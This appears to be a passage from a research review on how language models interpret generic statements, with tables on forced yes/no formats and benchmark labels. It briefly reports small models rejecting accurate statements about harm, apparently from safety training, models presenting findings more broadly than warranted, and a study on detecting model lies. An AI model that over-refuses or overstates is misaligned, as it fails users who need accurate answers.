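Newer models don't necessarily agree more closely with people. The correlation between a model's acceptability ratings and the average human ratings (1 would be perfect) was 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, but 0.68 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.58 for Qwen3.8-Flash.

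Most models also favoured properties that are characteristic of a kind, meaning that the kind is disposed to have them whether or not every member does. This helps explain why most of the larger models, like people, reject "Canadians are right-handed" even though they estimate that a high proportion of Canadians are. For most of the larger and reasoning models, prevalence and cue validity explained at most 24% of the variation. Adding ratings of how characteristic and how striking each property was raised the figure to between 33% and 50%, and nearly all of the increase came from the ratings of how characteristic it was. However, some models' ratings of what is characteristic are not trustworthy. Laying eggs should count as more characteristic of ducks than having a radio is of cars, but only seven of the twelve models clearly made such distinctions once Abassy and colleagues controlled for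 prevalence.

Whether a property was striking made almost no difference to whether models accepted a generic. Every model rated sentences like "Mosquitoes carry malaria" as the most striking, but none reliably accepted generics more readily for that reason, as Leslie's account predicts people do. The difference between models and people may be modest, however. Mirabile and colleagues found only a small effect of danger, and a 2026 study by Hermans and colleagues, cited by Abassy and colleagues, found one only at intermediate prevalence.

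Abassy and colleagues had the small models explain their reasoning before rating a sentence, to look for reasons that the psychological theories leave out. Explanations that ended in acceptance tended to contain words like "correct" and "accurately", while those that ended in rejection tended to contain "incorrect", "generalization" and "implies all". All twelve models then rated how factually accurate each sentence was and whether it claimed more than the facts warrant, which Abassy and colleagues call overreach. Accuracy had the largest weight in almost every model, and on the ConGen sentences it often doubled the share of variation explained. Accuracy and overreach also explained nearly everything that the psychological factors explained.

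This result is less surprising than it sounds, because "How factually accurate is this statement?" and "How acceptable is this sentence?" are similar questions. Abassy and colleagues know of no study that has asked people the accuracy question, so the result isn't evidence that truth affects models' judgments more than people's. Still, models rejected up to a quarter of the sentences they had rated as accurate. This fits examples like "Humans are over three years old", which is true of nearly everyone but is a poor generic statement.

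Language models rated generalisations about people lower than Ryu and colleagues' formula for human ratings predicts. People do this too, but less strongly. The models estimated that most engineers are male, yet rated "Engineers are male" as inaccurate and overreaching. If 30% of surgeons work with children and cue validity is neutral, the formula gives "Surgeons work with children" a rating of about −0.6, so a model would probably rate it even lower. No one has tested this sentence, though, and it carries less of a stereotype than the one about engineers.

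The other departure concerns "Ducks are female" and "Lions are male". Almost every model rejects both sentences, while people's average ratings are close to neutral, either because people are divided or because they see no clear answer.

### Changing a judgement from inside the model

A factor can correlate with acceptance without causing it, so Abassy and colleagues intervened in the six small models. As a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word or part of a word. For each factor, the researchers found a direction in which the hidden states changed as the model's rating of that factor changed, with the other factors held constant. They then shifted the hidden state in that direction while the model processed the acceptability question, and measured how much the expected acceptability rating changed. This rating is the average of the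 possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives to each.

A standard-sized shift towards "accurate" raised the rating by 0.59 to 2.50 points, depending on the model. Shifts of the same size in a random direction moved it by 0.11 at most. Shifts towards prevalence, cue validity and characteristic properties also raised the rating, while a shift towards overreach lowered it in all six models. The overreach question uses the same −3 to +3 scale, so shifting towards overreach would have raised the rating if the directions merely encoded "answer with a high number".

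Shifting towards "striking" also raised the rating, by 0.22 to 0.51 points. This seems to conflict with the finding that models ignore striking properties, but the standard shift can be larger than the actual differences between sentences. A second test swapped the positions of sentences with low and high ratings on a factor. The swap changed acceptability by at most 0.07 points for striking properties and by up to 1.79 points for accuracy, where the effect was clear in five of the six models.

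These interventions are better evidence of cause than the ratings alone, but they cover only small models and assume that each factor corresponds to a single direction.

### How broadly models apply a generic

Accepting a sentence does not settle how many people or things it covers. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) had 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rate research conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied 50 sets of responses each. The 18 conclusions, half from psychology and half from biomedicine, each came in three versions: a generic, a past-tense statement and a hedged one with "might" or "the study suggests". Raters used five-point scales to judge how widely a conclusion applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"),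 how credible it was, and how much impact it would have on them.

For the generic versions, the differences from laypeople's ratings were as follows:

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

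Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings, but both models gave higher ones on all three scales. When a conclusion was in the past tense, psychologists narrowed its scope by half a point more than laypeople did, while the two models narrowed it by 0.20 and 0.28 points less than laypeople did.

The participants also chose how they would report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was clear and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek was closer to the human participants and chose the "study suggests" wording 56% of the time.

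The high credibility ratings are hard to interpret because the conclusions were real findings from leading journals, and the models may have encountered other evidence for some of them in training. The scope ratings are more informative, but Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their scale doesn't separate how broad a sentence sounds from how broadly the rater thinks the finding holds. A hundred chats with two models also can't be treated as responses from a hundred independent participants.

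If the result carries over to occupations, a model that summarised a text about paediatric surgery as "surgeons work with children" might take the summary to apply to more surgeons than most human readers would.

### Drawing conclusions from a generic

People also draw conclusions from generics. A reasonable person who is told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Philosophers call this default reasoning. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models, none newer than 2024, on 20 patterns of default reasoning. The models could answer only "yes" or "no".

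On the 15 patterns that experts regard as uncontroversial, accuracy ranged from 96.5% for Claude 3 Opus to 6.5% for Code Llama 34B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so Code Llama consistently gave the wrong answer. Larger models were not always more accurate, as Gemma 2 9B scored 92.7% and Gemma 2 27B scored 86.4%.

The way the question was put mattered a great deal. Telling a model to reason step by step, which usually helps on hard problems, made many of the better models worse. Among those that had scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. The spread was wide:

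| Model | Direct question | Change with worked examples | Change with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | −6.8 | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | +2.0 | −12.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | +16.3 | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1% | −1.0 | −41.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50.8% | +25.1 | +5.5 |
| Code Llama 34B | 6.5% | +13.8 | +62.8 |

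Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong step-by-step answers of three models. Sometimes a model treated the generic as a claim about every member of the kind, so that one exception refuted it. Sometimes it required strict logical proof when the question called only for a reasonable inference. In other answers, the model rejected a good generic because it might not hold for an overwhelming majority, or reasoned sensibly but reached a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning.

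"Wrong" here means different from logicians' verdicts, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that ordinary people also resist some of these inferences. The drop in performance from step-by-step reasoning may not occur in the newest models, because developers have since trained models to reason at length.

A model can make three different mistakes with exceptions. It can read a generic as an "all" statement, reject a true generic once somebody names an exception, or change its answer because of something irrelevant to the question.

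### Reading a generic as "all"

The two models tested in *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) don't make this mistake, or at least not fully. The paper adapts an experiment on children and adults to models that process both images and text. A model learns that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have an invented property, such as the T9 hormone, and then answers whether the bear in a picture has it. Earlier comparisons of generics with quantifiers had not tested what a model infers about a single member of the kind. One of these, by Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024), looked at how people and models differ in their sensitivity to quantification.

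Padmanabhan and colleagues first tested ten models on recognising objects and on the words "all" and "some". Several answered "no" to questions like "Are all of the blocks on the table red?" even when 20 out of 20 were red. Only Qwen3-VL 4B and Qwen3-VL 8B did well enough to continue. Both gave "yes" the highest probability after "all bears", a lower one after "bears" and the lowest after "some bears", the same order as people. The prompts asked for "yes" or "no", but the researchers also read the probabilities, which showed differences in degree that one-word answers would not.

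They also examined the 8B model's hidden states. In the middle layers, "Every bear is daxable" was near "All bears are daxable", and "A bear is daxable" was near "Bears are daxable", so the model grouped the sentences by meaning more than by wording. It also seems to have treated singular and plural generics alike. Linguists distinguish the two, and the difference could matter for questions such as "Does a surgeon work with children?" and "Do surgeons work with children?", but an invented word like "daxable" gives a model no basis for the distinction.

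Older models did much worse when the question demanded strict logic. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether a conclusion "deductively follows" from a generic, and then asked again with "all" added to the premise. The right answer is "no" for the generic and "yes" for "all". Because the models could say only one or the other, the share of "yes" answers follows from the reported accuracy. These are averages over all 28 models, with one example for each pattern:

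| Premises | Conclusion | "Yes" with the generic | "Yes" with "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies. | 75% | 75% |
| Adults have driving licences. Mary doesn't have one. | Mary isn't an adult. | 66% | 69% |
| Birds fly. Whales swim. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies. | 70% | 65% |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety is a sparrow. | Tweety flies. | 69% | 68% |

(The experiment had four more patterns, but in most of them adding "all" makes the premises contradict each other.)

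Adding "all" made almost no difference. The models may have read the generic as "all", or they may have ignored the word "deductively" and answered the easier question of what is reasonable to infer. Some may have favoured "yes". A quarter to a third of the answers to the "all" versions were also wrong, so many of these models had trouble with elementary logic, and the averages are a poor guide to how the best ones performed.

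Leslie and colleagues found that people accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) tested language models more directly for this error. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B answered "yes" or "no" to 1,000 statements like "All birds can fly", and separately to exceptions like "Penguins cannot fly". The two GPT models rejected the "all" statement and accepted the exception for 71% of the generics. The reported figures imply that they accepted both for roughly a quarter, so ignorance of the exceptions can't explain most of their mistakes. Llama 2 gave the right pair of answers for only 26%, but it often rejected both statements or gave no usable answer, which suggests it had trouble with the task itself.

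In another test, Allaway and colleagues asked models for the five best quantifiers to put in front of a generic, and counted it as overgeneralisation if "all" or "every" was among them. Across this test and the yes/no one, models overgeneralised from under 10% to over 90% of generics. The criterion in the quantifier test is lenient, because a model that ranked "most" first and "all" fifth would still count as overgeneralising. Naming an exception in the question made GPT-4 offer "all" or "every" much less often, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 offered them more often.

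The quantifier that best fits a generic also varies from one sentence to another. Cilleruelo and colleagues, who published ConGen in 2025, estimated it by putting "all", "most" or "some" in front of a generic and checking which made the rest of the sentence most predictable to a model. Abassy and colleagues repeated this with their six small models. "All" fitted best for 30–42% of the ConGen sentences and "some" for 19–27%, close to the fifth that Cilleruelo and colleagues had reported for "some". "All" tended to go with the most prevalent properties and "some" with the least prevalent. If models treated every generic as an "all" statement, "all" should have fitted best far more often. In 2026, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues argued that no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning.

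The evidence suggests that recent models make a milder form of the mistake. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 applied generics more broadly than people did, and the small models in Abassy and colleagues' study sometimes rejected a generic on the grounds that it "implies all". But the two Qwen3-VL models distinguished generics from statements with "all".

### Dropping a true generic because of an exception

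"Birds fly" stays true when someone points out that penguins don't. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested whether models still accept such generalisations after being shown an exception. They asked seven open-weight models, including Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, whether everyday generics like "Birds fly" are true, and kept only those to which a model said "yes". They then added an exception, such as "Penguins don't fly", and asked again. They also tested abstract generics like "Birds have property P", with exceptions like "Eagles do not have property P". The models could answer only "yes" or "no".

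After an exception, agreement fell significantly in all seven models on both sets, and it fell to zero in four of them on the abstract sentences.

Leidinger and colleagues describe this as consistent with human reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with their starting point, that people keep believing "Birds fly" after hearing about penguins, while a reasoner who followed classical logic would reject it. The models' responses to the abstract sentences are easier to defend. If all we know about property P is that eagles lack it, that is evidence against "Birds have property P". But penguins give no new information to a model that has already accepted "Birds fly", since any large collection of text mentions them.

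Allaway and colleagues found a similar drop with conclusions about a single animal. Given "Sheep have horns" and "A Yeb is a sheep", GPT-4 agreed 98.5% of the time that "A Yeb has horns" logically follows, and GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed 88.5% of the time. When the researchers mentioned sheep whose horns have been removed for safety reasons, agreement fell to 73% for GPT-4 and 12% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Strictly, "no" was the right answer even before the researchers mentioned the exception, because a generic doesn't guarantee anything about a particular sheep. So the exception moved the models towards the right answer for a poor reason.

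Allaway and colleagues offer a partial excuse. In conversation, people assume that a remark is relevant, so someone who brings up hornless sheep may be hinting that the Yeb is one of them. This excuse is weaker for "Birds fly", because the question is still about birds in general.

In Kirkpatrick and Sterken's study, most of the newer and larger models did better when the exception was plainly about something else. Suppose heavy blocks are on the table, and blocks A and B are both heavy, but A isn't on the table. One can still reasonably infer that B is on the table. But on this pattern, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o did no better than chance, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did significantly worse.

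These experiments do not show whether models from 2025 and 2026 still drop true generics in this way, because neither Abassy and colleagues, Peters and colleagues, nor Padmanabhan and colleagues named an exception and asked again after presenting a statement.

### Changing the answer for irrelevant reasons

Leidinger and colleagues included two controls in which the added sentence gave no reason to withdraw a "yes", and these make the models' results look worse. In one, the added sentence supported the generic, as "Owls fly" supports "Birds fly". In the other, it was unrelated to the generic, like "Hoes can be used to cut grass".

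Agreement nevertheless fell significantly for every model in both cases. Supporting examples usually lowered it less, but on the abstract sentences they brought Mixtral's agreement below 10%. Unrelated sentences brought four of the seven models below 50% on the everyday generics and five of them below 20% on the abstract ones. OpenHermes 2.5 was the steadiest model, and its agreement stayed above 85% on both sets when the added sentence was unrelated.

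The repeated question can't fully explain the change, although being asked again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Agreement with the everyday generics also fell when Leidinger and colleagues put the added sentence and the question in a fresh conversation. The models weren't simply drifting towards "no" either, because after an unrelated sentence they accepted some generics that they had rejected at first.

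If a remark about garden tools can turn a "yes" into a "no", part of the drop after "Penguins don't fly" is probably unrelated to the exception. To isolate the exception's effect, one would have to compare the result after "Penguins don't fly" with the result after an unrelated sentence, not with the original 100%.

The better models in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's study generally ignored irrelevant facts, such as whales swimming when the question was about a bird. But the order of the premises affected their answers, although it makes no logical difference. When "Mary doesn't have a driving licence" came before "Adults have driving licences", one version of GPT-4 Turbo fell below chance, while the GPT-4o models improved. Small changes to a question's wording, such as "conclude" for "infer", left the pattern of answers across models almost the same, but one rewording produced answers that had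 no correlation with the original ones.

A related problem is that models may judge a sentence's grammar or potential for harm instead of whether the generalisation holds. In Abassy and colleagues' 2026 study, almost every model accepted "Tables are 10 feet long", although half of them rated it as inaccurate. Some of the explanations suggest that the models were judging whether the sentence was well formed. Five of the six small models rejected "Knives cut people" after rating it as accurate, perhaps because safety training had made them more likely to reject statements about harm. The study used only one wording per question, so it can't show how easily a model's answer about the same sentence changes when the question is reworded.

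### What the models were allowed to answer

Most of the evidence for outright mistakes comes from older models that had to choose between "yes" and "no":

| Study | Newest models tested | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abassy and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash (2026) | −3 to +3, with 0 for "Not sure" |
| Peters and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | five-point scales |
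| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL (2025) | yes or no, measured by probability |
| Kirkpatrick and Sterken | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o (2024) | yes or no |
| Allaway and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | yes or no; in one test, a list of quantifiers |
| Leidinger and colleagues | open-weight models of 7B to 8x7B (2023) | yes or no |

The yes-or-no format matters most for the penguin experiment. Someone who has just heard that penguins don't fly might want to answer "Birds fly" with "Generally, yes". A model limited to "yes" and "no" may have picked "no" because it read the sentence as "all birds fly", or because "no" seemed the safer way to acknowledge the penguins. Allaway and colleagues' list of quantifiers suggests that some models could have done better with more freedom in how they answered. GPT-4 often produced phrases like "only female" or "only domestic", which keep the generalisation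 while accounting for the exceptions. The corresponding answer about surgeons would be that paediatric surgeons work with children.

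## What does a forced yes or no do to a model's answer?

A model that must answer "yes" or "no" can give an answer that is false, true but misleading, or more dependent on the layout of the question than on what the model has learned about surgeons.

Suppose someone asks "Does this surgeon work with children?" without saying which surgeon. If 30% of surgeons work with children, as in the invented example above, a model that always says "no" will be wrong about three surgeons in ten, and a bare "no" doesn't show that the model was guessing. With "Do surgeons work with children?", the bigger risk is that a true answer will mislead. "Yes" may be acceptable by ordinary standards, but it led the listener in the earlier worked example to expect 58% of surgeons to work with children. If a model says "yes" when the prompt ends with "Answer yes or no" and "no" when it ends with "Answer no or yes",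 the order of the options is affecting its answer, and neither answer is good evidence of what it would say about surgeons in its own words.

### Datasets with only two labels

Researchers often test models on datasets in which every question has a gold label, the answer counted as correct. If the only labels are "yes" and "no", whoever builds the dataset must either leave out questions without a clean answer or give them labels that don't fit.

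For *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) collected 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google. An annotator decided whether a question was comprehensible, unambiguous and factual, then looked for a Wikipedia passage that answered it, and marked the answer as "yes" or "no". Questions that failed at any step were excluded. An annotator might well have rejected "Do surgeons work with children?" as ambiguous.

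Some ambiguous questions stayed in the dataset. Three of the researchers labelled 110 questions themselves, discussing their disagreements until they had a single answer, and differed from the original annotator on 11. The annotator had misread the passage in five of these cases, but the other six questions were ambiguous or debatable. The researchers judged the overall agreement good enough to rely on one annotator per question, so the labels don't show which questions people would have disagreed on.

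Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) built *CommonsenseQA 2.0* from a game in which they paid players to write yes/no questions that an AI opponent would get wrong. Other players checked each question and could choose "True", "False", "Don't know", "Bad question" or "Sensitive". The researchers merged the last three into one category and discarded the questions that their labelling model put there, along with any it labelled with low confidence. After this and other filters, 14,343 of 144,682 questions remained. A player who didn't know whether surgeons work with children would have counted towards the same category as one who knew the facts but thought neither "True" nor "False" was right. Players also lost points for discarded questions, which gave them a reason to avoid writing disputable ones.

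About 10% of the remaining questions use a word or phrase from a list of frequency terms running from "always" to "never", and about 11% use a quantity word such as "all", "some" or "most". These words often make a yes/no answer possible, as "always" does in the question about surgeons, but they don't guarantee it, since "almost always" has no agreed cut-off.

The AI opponent had learned partly from 50,000 yes/no questions that came from games of Twenty Questions. According to *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* (2021), players of those games could answer "always", "usually", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never". That paper reduced the five answers to two by grouping together everything except "never". With the same grouping, "sometimes" and "always" would be the same answer to the surgeon question.

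### How many questions have a disputable answer?

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, examined 250 questions, half from the original CommonsenseQA and half from Social IQa, which is about social situations. These questions have three or five options rather than "yes" and "no", but only one counts as correct. Participants rated each option from "impossible" to "very likely" without seeing the others. For 22.4% of the questions, the highest-rated option was not the gold label. In one, Ash has made up for a failed test by retaking it, and the question is whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. Participants found "proud" most plausible, but the gold label is a different option.

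The researchers read these problem questions and often found ambiguity or answer options that didn't fit. Nine language models chose the gold label for an average of 54% of the problem questions from Social IQa, compared with 84% of the other questions. People chose it for 71% and 94%, respectively. A low score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks common sense.

Still, when participants saw all the options together and had to pick one, the majority choice matched the gold label in over 87% of cases. Some of the mismatches probably arose because people rated close alternatives separately, so the mismatches don't show that a fifth of the questions are flawed.

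In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) checked their test of common misconceptions by giving an outside researcher 100 questions, each with one answer they considered true and one they considered false. The researcher chose the supposedly false answer on 7%. Lin and colleagues suspect about half of these were real disagreements and the rest were mistakes, since the researcher spent less than two minutes per question. They reworded 43 of their 817 questions to make them less ambiguous, but doubted that disagreement could fall below 0.5% for informal, conversational questions.

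More recent audits have found similar problems. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, a study of long conversations, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) screened 3,270 BoolQ questions and flagged those that were out of date, matters of opinion or too thin in meaning. They used 999 questions, but the others weren't necessarily all faulty. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit of 15 sets of Arabic test questions that removed 5.3% of 69,168 items for faults of all kinds. In one set, about Arab culture, the most common fault was that a question was ambiguous or underspecified.

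Questions with no single right answer need different treatment from questions with wrong labels, which can be corrected. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrected the wrong labels it found in fact-checking datasets and moved the ambiguous examples into a separate collection. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that items without a stable best answer may still be usable for training, where noise averages out, but are poor for ranking models because models are scored as if every label were correct.

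None of these audits counted generics, so the share of disputable labels due to exceptions within a kind is unknown. The filtering may also hide the problem, because if annotators discard most questions that lack a clean "yes" or "no", a high score is little evidence of how a model handles such questions, which people still ask.

### When the format decides the answer

Even with a flawless dataset, a model's choice may depend on how the options are worded. The clearest evidence comes from moral questions. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. 404 Media illustrates one of their findings with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might say "no" when asked whether to leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay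 on the call rather than help, even though you must do one or the other.

In a preregistered study with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 tended to answer "no", so the phrasing of a question could change which action they endorsed. GPT-4o and the human participants did not show this tendency.

This result doesn't show why a model favours "no". When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?", it gives a favourable verdict, uses the word "yes" and, if the prompt said "yes or no", picks the option printed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences in 1.35 million trials, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with various reasoning settings.

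Huang independently varied whether the question said "approve" or "oppose" and whether "yes" or "no" came first. "Yes" to "approve" and "no" to "oppose" should express the same decision. A model that tends to choose the same word in either order is influenced by the word, while one whose choice changes with the order is influenced by position. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with "A" and "B", and swapped the letters' meanings and order too. A model that still tends to affirm whatever the question proposes has what Huang calls verdict attachment.

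Each influence has a score from −1 to +1, and positive scores mean a pull towards "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall yes/no pull of −0.91, the largest in the study. The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21, while verdict attachment was close to zero. Some of this model's data were incomplete. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased, with an overall pull of −0.08, but its verdict attachment was +0.42. An evaluator who only swapped "approve" and "oppose" would have ranked Sonnet 4.5 as the worst model and Luna among the best.

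Every configuration showed at least one pull that was clearly different from zero. Reasoning reduced some of these pulls, moving Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 points closer to zero, but Luna's verdict attachment was still +0.22 at the highest effort tested.

The format mattered most when a model was undecided. Huang measured each model's stance θ by having it rate both courses of action on numerical scales and taking the difference, which gives a number from −1 to +1. The chance of choosing a course is then roughly

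p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ ± m)/s)

Here m is the strength of the format's push. It is added when the format favours that course and subtracted when it favours the other. s describes how gradually the choice changes with the stance, and a small s means the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other.

The same equation can illustrate the surgeon questions, with θ as the model's leaning towards "yes". The stances below are invented, and m and s are both set at 0.2:

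| Question | θ | Chance of "yes" if the format favours "yes" | Chance of "yes" if the format favours "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do some surgeons work with children? | 0.8 | 99% | 95% |
| Do surgeons work with children? | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Does a surgeon always work with children? | −0.8 | 5% | 1% |

The same push that barely affects the questions with "some" and "always" reverses the usual answer to the generic one.

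### What carries over from moral questions

Huang's models were choosing between courses of action, not judging facts about a kind, so the sizes of the pulls may be quite different for questions about surgeons. The finding that format matters more when a model has no firm answer seems likely to carry over. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' responses, though this evidence also comes from moral questions.

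Testing a model by swapping a question for its opposite requires more care with generics. If someone must either stay in a meeting or leave it, the answer to one of the two questions has to be "yes". But if 30% of surgeons work with children, it may be correct to answer "no" to both "Surgeons work with children" and "Surgeons don't work with children". A model that rejects both could be biased towards "no", or it could be responding correctly to a truth-value gap. A fairer test would pair "Do all surgeons work with children?" with "Is there a surgeon who doesn't work with children?", because the answer to exactly one of those is "yes".

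A forced yes or no can be arbitrary when a question has no answer. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked models yes/no questions such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" Answers given after a lie differed enough from those given after a truthful statement to help detect the lie. Since the questions were meaningless, the difference must have come from the preceding conversation.

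### Does free text solve the problem?

For Huang's dilemmas, letting the models answer in free text removed most of the influence of format. Two other models separately classified the decision in each answer. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored and never assigned opposite decisions. The decisions also correlated well with the numerical ratings (median 0.87).

Even when the models answered in free text, both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers. Deciding this often is reasonable when the question is which of two things to do. It would be less reassuring if models settled as quickly on one reading of an ambiguous question.

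In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions have several plausible interpretations. One of their examples, "Who played Annie?", has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Ten models answered the questions freely and, in a separate task, judged whether each question was ambiguous.

Most of the models recognised many of the ambiguous questions, often 60–80% of them. Yet when asked to answer, they did so more than 95% of the time instead of asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but only on about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

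Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect ambiguity without showing it, and suggest that this is because training rewards direct answers. Their results only partly support the first claim. Most models were worse at recognising unambiguous questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their apparent awareness came from a tendency to label any question ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and identified only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions. The experiment didn't test the training explanation. Its newest models were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, so the results may not apply to the models of late 2026.

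The result is also hard to apply to surgeons, because a count of clarifying questions would miss a good direct answer that needs none, such as "Some do, especially paediatric surgeons, but many treat only adults." Still, the way the models explained ambiguity is a bad sign for the surgeon question. People often explained an ambiguity as unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be about a continent or a single battle. The models cited scope much less often and more often cited a name shared by several people or things. Not knowing which surgeons a question covers is closer to a problem of scope.

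Free text helps less if a grader converts it into two categories. In TruthfulQA, human graders choose among 13 descriptions of an answer, each with a fixed score, and anything below 0.5 counts as false. "Mostly true" scores 0.9 and "sometimes true" scores 0.2, so if a model wrote "Surgeons work with children", the answer would count as true or false depending on which of these two descriptions the grader thought fitted better. Lin and colleagues also trained a model to do the grading, and it tended to misclassify qualified answers. For example, it marked as false an answer that correctly explained that the effect of swallowing powdered glass depends on the size of the particles.

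### What disappears when a model settles the meaning

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that the harm can go beyond a single bad answer. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning. They group the risks into three levels: people may stop working through hard cases themselves, the answers may hide other interpretations and borderline cases, and over time one interpretation may become standard because so many people and systems reuse it.

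Their examples include an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to check whether library books contained "sex acts", which a state law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, but someone who sees only a "yes" or "no" can't tell that. They also cite research on a US tax authority tool that asks taxpayers yes/no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary", and can give a definite result even where courts disagree. In both examples, they say, the user may need a short explanation of why the question is hard.

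A hospital could create the same problem by having a model tag each staff member as "works with children" or "doesn't work with children". A surgeon who operated on two sixteen-year-olds last year would get one of the tags, and later users of the database would have no reason to suspect that the case was borderline. Anyone who then trained another model on the database would be using the first model's guess as a gold label.

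People and institutions settle unclear meanings too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because they do it at great scale, their answers sound final, and there is usually no procedure for appealing them. The argument is conceptual, and the examples show that such harms are possible, not how common they are. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful, and they exclude cases where the context makes one meaning clearly correct. "Does a surgeon always work with children?" is probably such a case when nobody has mentioned a particular surgeon.

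### The case for forcing a choice

Many decisions have only two options, such as whether a hospital requires a surgeon to have a background check for work with children. But the decision usually depends on a rule that the question leaves out. A surgeon with two sixteen-year-old patients needs a check if the hospital checks anyone who ever treats a patient under eighteen, but not if it checks only staff who treat children every week. A model can give a useful "yes" or "no" if it has the rule, but otherwise it has to guess which staff the hospital checks.

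Forced choice also makes scores easy to calculate and compare. It prevents a model from scoring well by avoiding every question, which can happen with looser formats. Under TruthfulQA's definition, a model that always says "No comment" is perfectly truthful, so Lin and colleagues also graded how informative the answers were. An "unknown" option raises the same problem.

Forced choice does not cause every distortion. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that models judged people's competence from their faces, apparently with a stronger bias than human participants. The exaggeration also appeared when the models used nine-point scales instead of choosing between two options.

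Evaluators can correct for some of the effects of format while keeping binary answers. When Huang averaged each model's choices over the balanced versions of a question, the averages matched the free-text decisions about as well as the numerical ratings did. But averaging can't distinguish a model that is unsure of the facts from one that favours neither answer because the facts are mixed. Either might answer "yes" to half the versions of "Do surgeons work with children?"

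A forced yes or no does little harm when the question contains its own cut-off. The best example is the "always" question, where the answer is plainly "no". If 30% of surgeons work with children, the answers to "Do any surgeons work with children?", "Do most?" and "Do all?" are "yes", "no" and "no". Together, these answers convey the mixed picture that a single yes or no to "Do surgeons work with children?" can't, but someone has to ask all three questions.

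## What should the third answer say: "maybe", "sometimes", "it depends" or "unknown"?

As a third answer, "sometimes" means that cases differ, "it depends" means that another fact or choice would decide the answer, and "unknown" means that evidence is missing. "Maybe" can mean any of these, so it is easy to use but hard to interpret. Existing datasets include versions of all four, often with definitions that the words don't suggest.

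### What the existing labels mean

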